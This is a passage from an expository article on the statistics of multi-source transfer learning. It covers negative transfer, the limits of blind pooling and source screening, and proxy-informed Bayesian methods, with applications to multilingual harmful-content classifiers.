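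The same pattern appears in a simple case with two sources. Suppose we have 100 target measurements, each with variance 1, and 9,000 measurements from each source. The sources' true means differ by 0.1, and one of them equals the target's true mean, but we don't know which. The target's sample mean has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the difference between the sources, so we can't reliably use it to tell which source matches.

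| Method | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.0100 |
| Average of the two source means | 0.0026 |
| Target pooled with the matching source | 0.0001 |

A learner given everything except which source matches the target can cut its error to about a quarter of what it would get from target data alone, but it cannot get close to the error of a learner that is also given the identity of the matching source.

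With a single source, a method can get nearly all the gain and still be protected against harm. *Adaptive transfer learning* (2021) describes a procedure that comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate without knowing how source and target are related. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, prove a similar result for support vector machines, a type of classifier. Their method uses the source to propose a classifier and independent target data to check it. It comes within a logarithmic factor of the best rate when the source is useful, and within the same factor of the rate achievable with target data alone when the source is misleading in any way. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the target but not about the source.

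Chen and Feng also find that a biased source can replace only a limited number of target examples, as in the earlier example of estimating a mean. In their model, $m$ source examples are worth about

$$\frac{ms^2}{1+m\tau^2}$$

target examples, where $s$ is the strength of the signal that the source shares with the target, and $\tau$ limits how far the source can point in a different direction. However large the source, it is worth at most $s^2/\tau^2$ target examples.

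With several sources, the held-out comparison described in the previous section still limits the loss from negative transfer, though validation adds overhead. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a method that both limits this loss and achieves the full gain whenever good sources are present.

### A dozen sources instead of billions

Real pools have far fewer sources than these constructions. The fourteen-language study had thirteen sources for each target, and the smallest dataset had 2,060 training posts. A pool would need about $2^{2059}$ sources labelled by coin flips, a number with 620 digits, for even one perfectly clean source of that size to have a likely double among them. All known impossibility results for this type of classification require the number of sources to grow at least exponentially with the data per source. Hanneke and Xu also note that blind pooling is nearly optimal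 when there are very few sources compared with the data in each, at most a power of the logarithm of $n$. What happens between these extremes is unknown.

But it would be wrong to conclude that a dozen sources are always safe. Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, study the estimation of parameters instead of classification, and there two sources can be enough to cause trouble. They compare the best adaptive method's squared error with that of an oracle that knows a limit on each source's contrast. For a fixed number of sources, two or more, the worst-case ratio is of the order of

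$$\max\left(\frac{n}{d\,n_0},\,1\right),$$

where $n$ is the size of each source, $n_0$ that of the target, and $d$ the number of parameters. With $n=9{,}000$, $n_0=100$ and one parameter, the ratio can be around 90. With ten parameters it is 9, and with 1,024, as in a layer on top of a typical encoder, the adaptive method can match the oracle up to a constant.

That is reassuring for two or three sources, but adaptation gets harder as the number of sources grows. With 1,024 parameters and the same sample sizes, adaptation is possible in theory with up to about three sources and impossible with many more than eleven. A pool of thirteen is close to the upper limit. These figures leave out constants, and the theory assumes that every dataset gives a reasonable estimate on its own, which 100 posts cannot do for 1,024 parameters. The figures still suggest that the astronomical numbers in the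 classification theorems do not prove that a small pool is safe.

The noise condition can also make screening largely unnecessary. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that if $\beta=1$, blind pooling is close to optimal, because even the less relevant sources then contribute useful evidence. Harmful content probably doesn't meet this condition, since annotators often disagree, as PolyGuard's did, and may split almost evenly on some posts. Taking the majority of five votes turns a 60–40 split into about 68–32, but it doesn't change an even split.

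### When most of the data are good

Blind pooling also works at higher noise levels if enough of the data come from good sources. Hanneke and Kpotufe bound its error in terms of the share of good data. Compared with pooling only the good sources, and assuming these have a transfer exponent of 1, blind pooling raises the guaranteed excess risk by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{\text{all data}}{\text{good data}}\right)^{(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)},$$

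apart from constants and logarithms. In the noisiest case, $\beta=0$, this is a square root. If half the data are good, the factor is 1.4, and if 1 percent are good, it is 10.

Pooling becomes dangerous when the good data are a tiny share of the total, which can happen with a single large source. Suppose there are 30 target posts, half of them of a disputed kind, and the target's annotators give 75 percent of those the right label. The source has 9,000 disputed posts, and its labels are right 50.05 percent of the time. Chance alone typically gives one label in the source a lead of about 95 posts, far more than the right label's lead of seven or eight in the target data. The pooled classifier chooses the wrong label for the disputed posts about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for the target-only one, and that mistake adds 25 percentage points to the error rate. The negative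 transfer is severe even though both datasets favour the same classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a general version of this result.

All these positive results assume that one classifier is best for the target and every source. Conflicting labelling rules for hate speech, such as those on insults to individuals, violate this assumption, so the guarantees for pooling and ranking no longer apply. The impossibility theorems also make this assumption, but their conclusion holds without it. As Hanneke and Xu point out, if no method can always find the good sources when they all share a best classifier, no method can when they don't.

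The Persian results suggest that this matters in practice. Full pooling lowered the Persian score by 16 points. Persian and the three other languages in its cluster supplied about 29,000 of the 97,000 posts in the full pool. If those were the good data, the bound for $\beta=0$ would put the excess risk from full pooling at about half of that from training on Persian alone, ignoring constants. Those constants could be large, and fine-tuning a language model differs from the idealised training in the theorem. But conflicting labels, or words whose meanings vary by place, are a plausible reason why the score fell.

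Contradictory sources also limit what screening can achieve. A source whose labels are systematically reversed contains plenty of information, but only for a learner that flips them. Chen and Feng prove that in such a case, choosing better weights for the original labels can leave the error far above the lowest achievable level. The Mastodon servers with opposite rules were an extreme example of such sources.

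### Knowledge from outside the data

The data can't always show which sources are good, so it helps to know something about them in advance, even if only a limit on how far the source can be from the target. For linear regression, *A Class of Geometric Structures in Transfer Learning* (2022) shows that with such a limit, an estimator can have a lower worst-case error than one that uses only the target data. In the earlier example of 100 target and 900 source measurements, suppose the gap is certain to be at most 0.1. A developer can then use the weights that are best for a gap of exactly 0.1, and the squared error will be at most 0.0053, compared with 0.01 for the target alone. With a limit of 1, the guaranteed improvement is only about 1 percent.

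Chakraborty and Maity show that knowing the order of the sources, or knowing that they form a few clusters, also reduces the penalty for adaptation. A native speaker or a moderator might provide a rough order. Linguistic similarity is easier to obtain, but it predicts transfer weakly, so an order based on it would have many sources in the wrong place.

Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski (2024), in *Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources*, use indirect information about the target, which they call proxy information. Their method, PROMPT, needs no labelled target data and doesn't need to know which source examples belong together. It separates what all tasks share, such as the effect of a medical treatment, from what differs between them, such as the quality of care in a clinic. It has three steps:

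1. **Learn about the target.** Proxy information, such as an expert's opinion of the clinic, gives a probability for each possible value of the target's own parameters.
2. **Weight the source examples.** A relevance function gives each example a weight according to how well it fits those values. The method raises the example's likelihood to the power of the weight, so a weight of zero removes its influence.
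3. **Combine the two.** The weighted examples and the proxy information together give the predictions for the target.

For a safety classifier, the proxy could be a Malay moderator's answers about whether local rules cover insults to individuals. The relevance function would then give a low weight to source posts whose labels are unlikely under those rules. Unlike a search for similar texts, this could account for conflicting labels. The study did not test it on harmful content.

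Negative transfer here has a different meaning, which is that the source data on average make the learner less confident in the true value of the shared parameters than it was before. Sloman and colleagues show that the risk depends on how closely the relevance function's weights follow the probability that the target would have produced each example. As long as the proxy is at least somewhat informative, its accuracy doesn't affect this risk. A poor proxy can still make the predictions worse, because the method also uses it to estimate the target's own parameters.

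The theorem puts an upper limit on the information gained from the sources, and this limit falls as the weighted model fits worse. A sufficiently bad fit makes negative transfer certain, but a good fit doesn't rule it out. A developer can't measure fidelity directly, since that would require knowing the true shared parameters. Sloman and colleagues estimate the weights from the source data and the model, and in their synthetic examples they refine the weights over several rounds. They have not established when this refinement converges.

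In simulations with a high risk of negative transfer, PROMPT generally recovered the shared effect better than ordinary Bayesian learning, even when some of the expert's answers were wrong. The researchers also tested PROMPT on data from 24 studies of smoking-cessation treatments, with each study in turn as the target. It predicted the outcomes better in most cases but much worse in a few, and the researchers could not say what those few had in common. The proxy information in this test was simulated, and PROMPT's advantage shrank as the proxy became more informative. Both methods used the source data, so the test doesn't show whether either one beat a target-only baseline.
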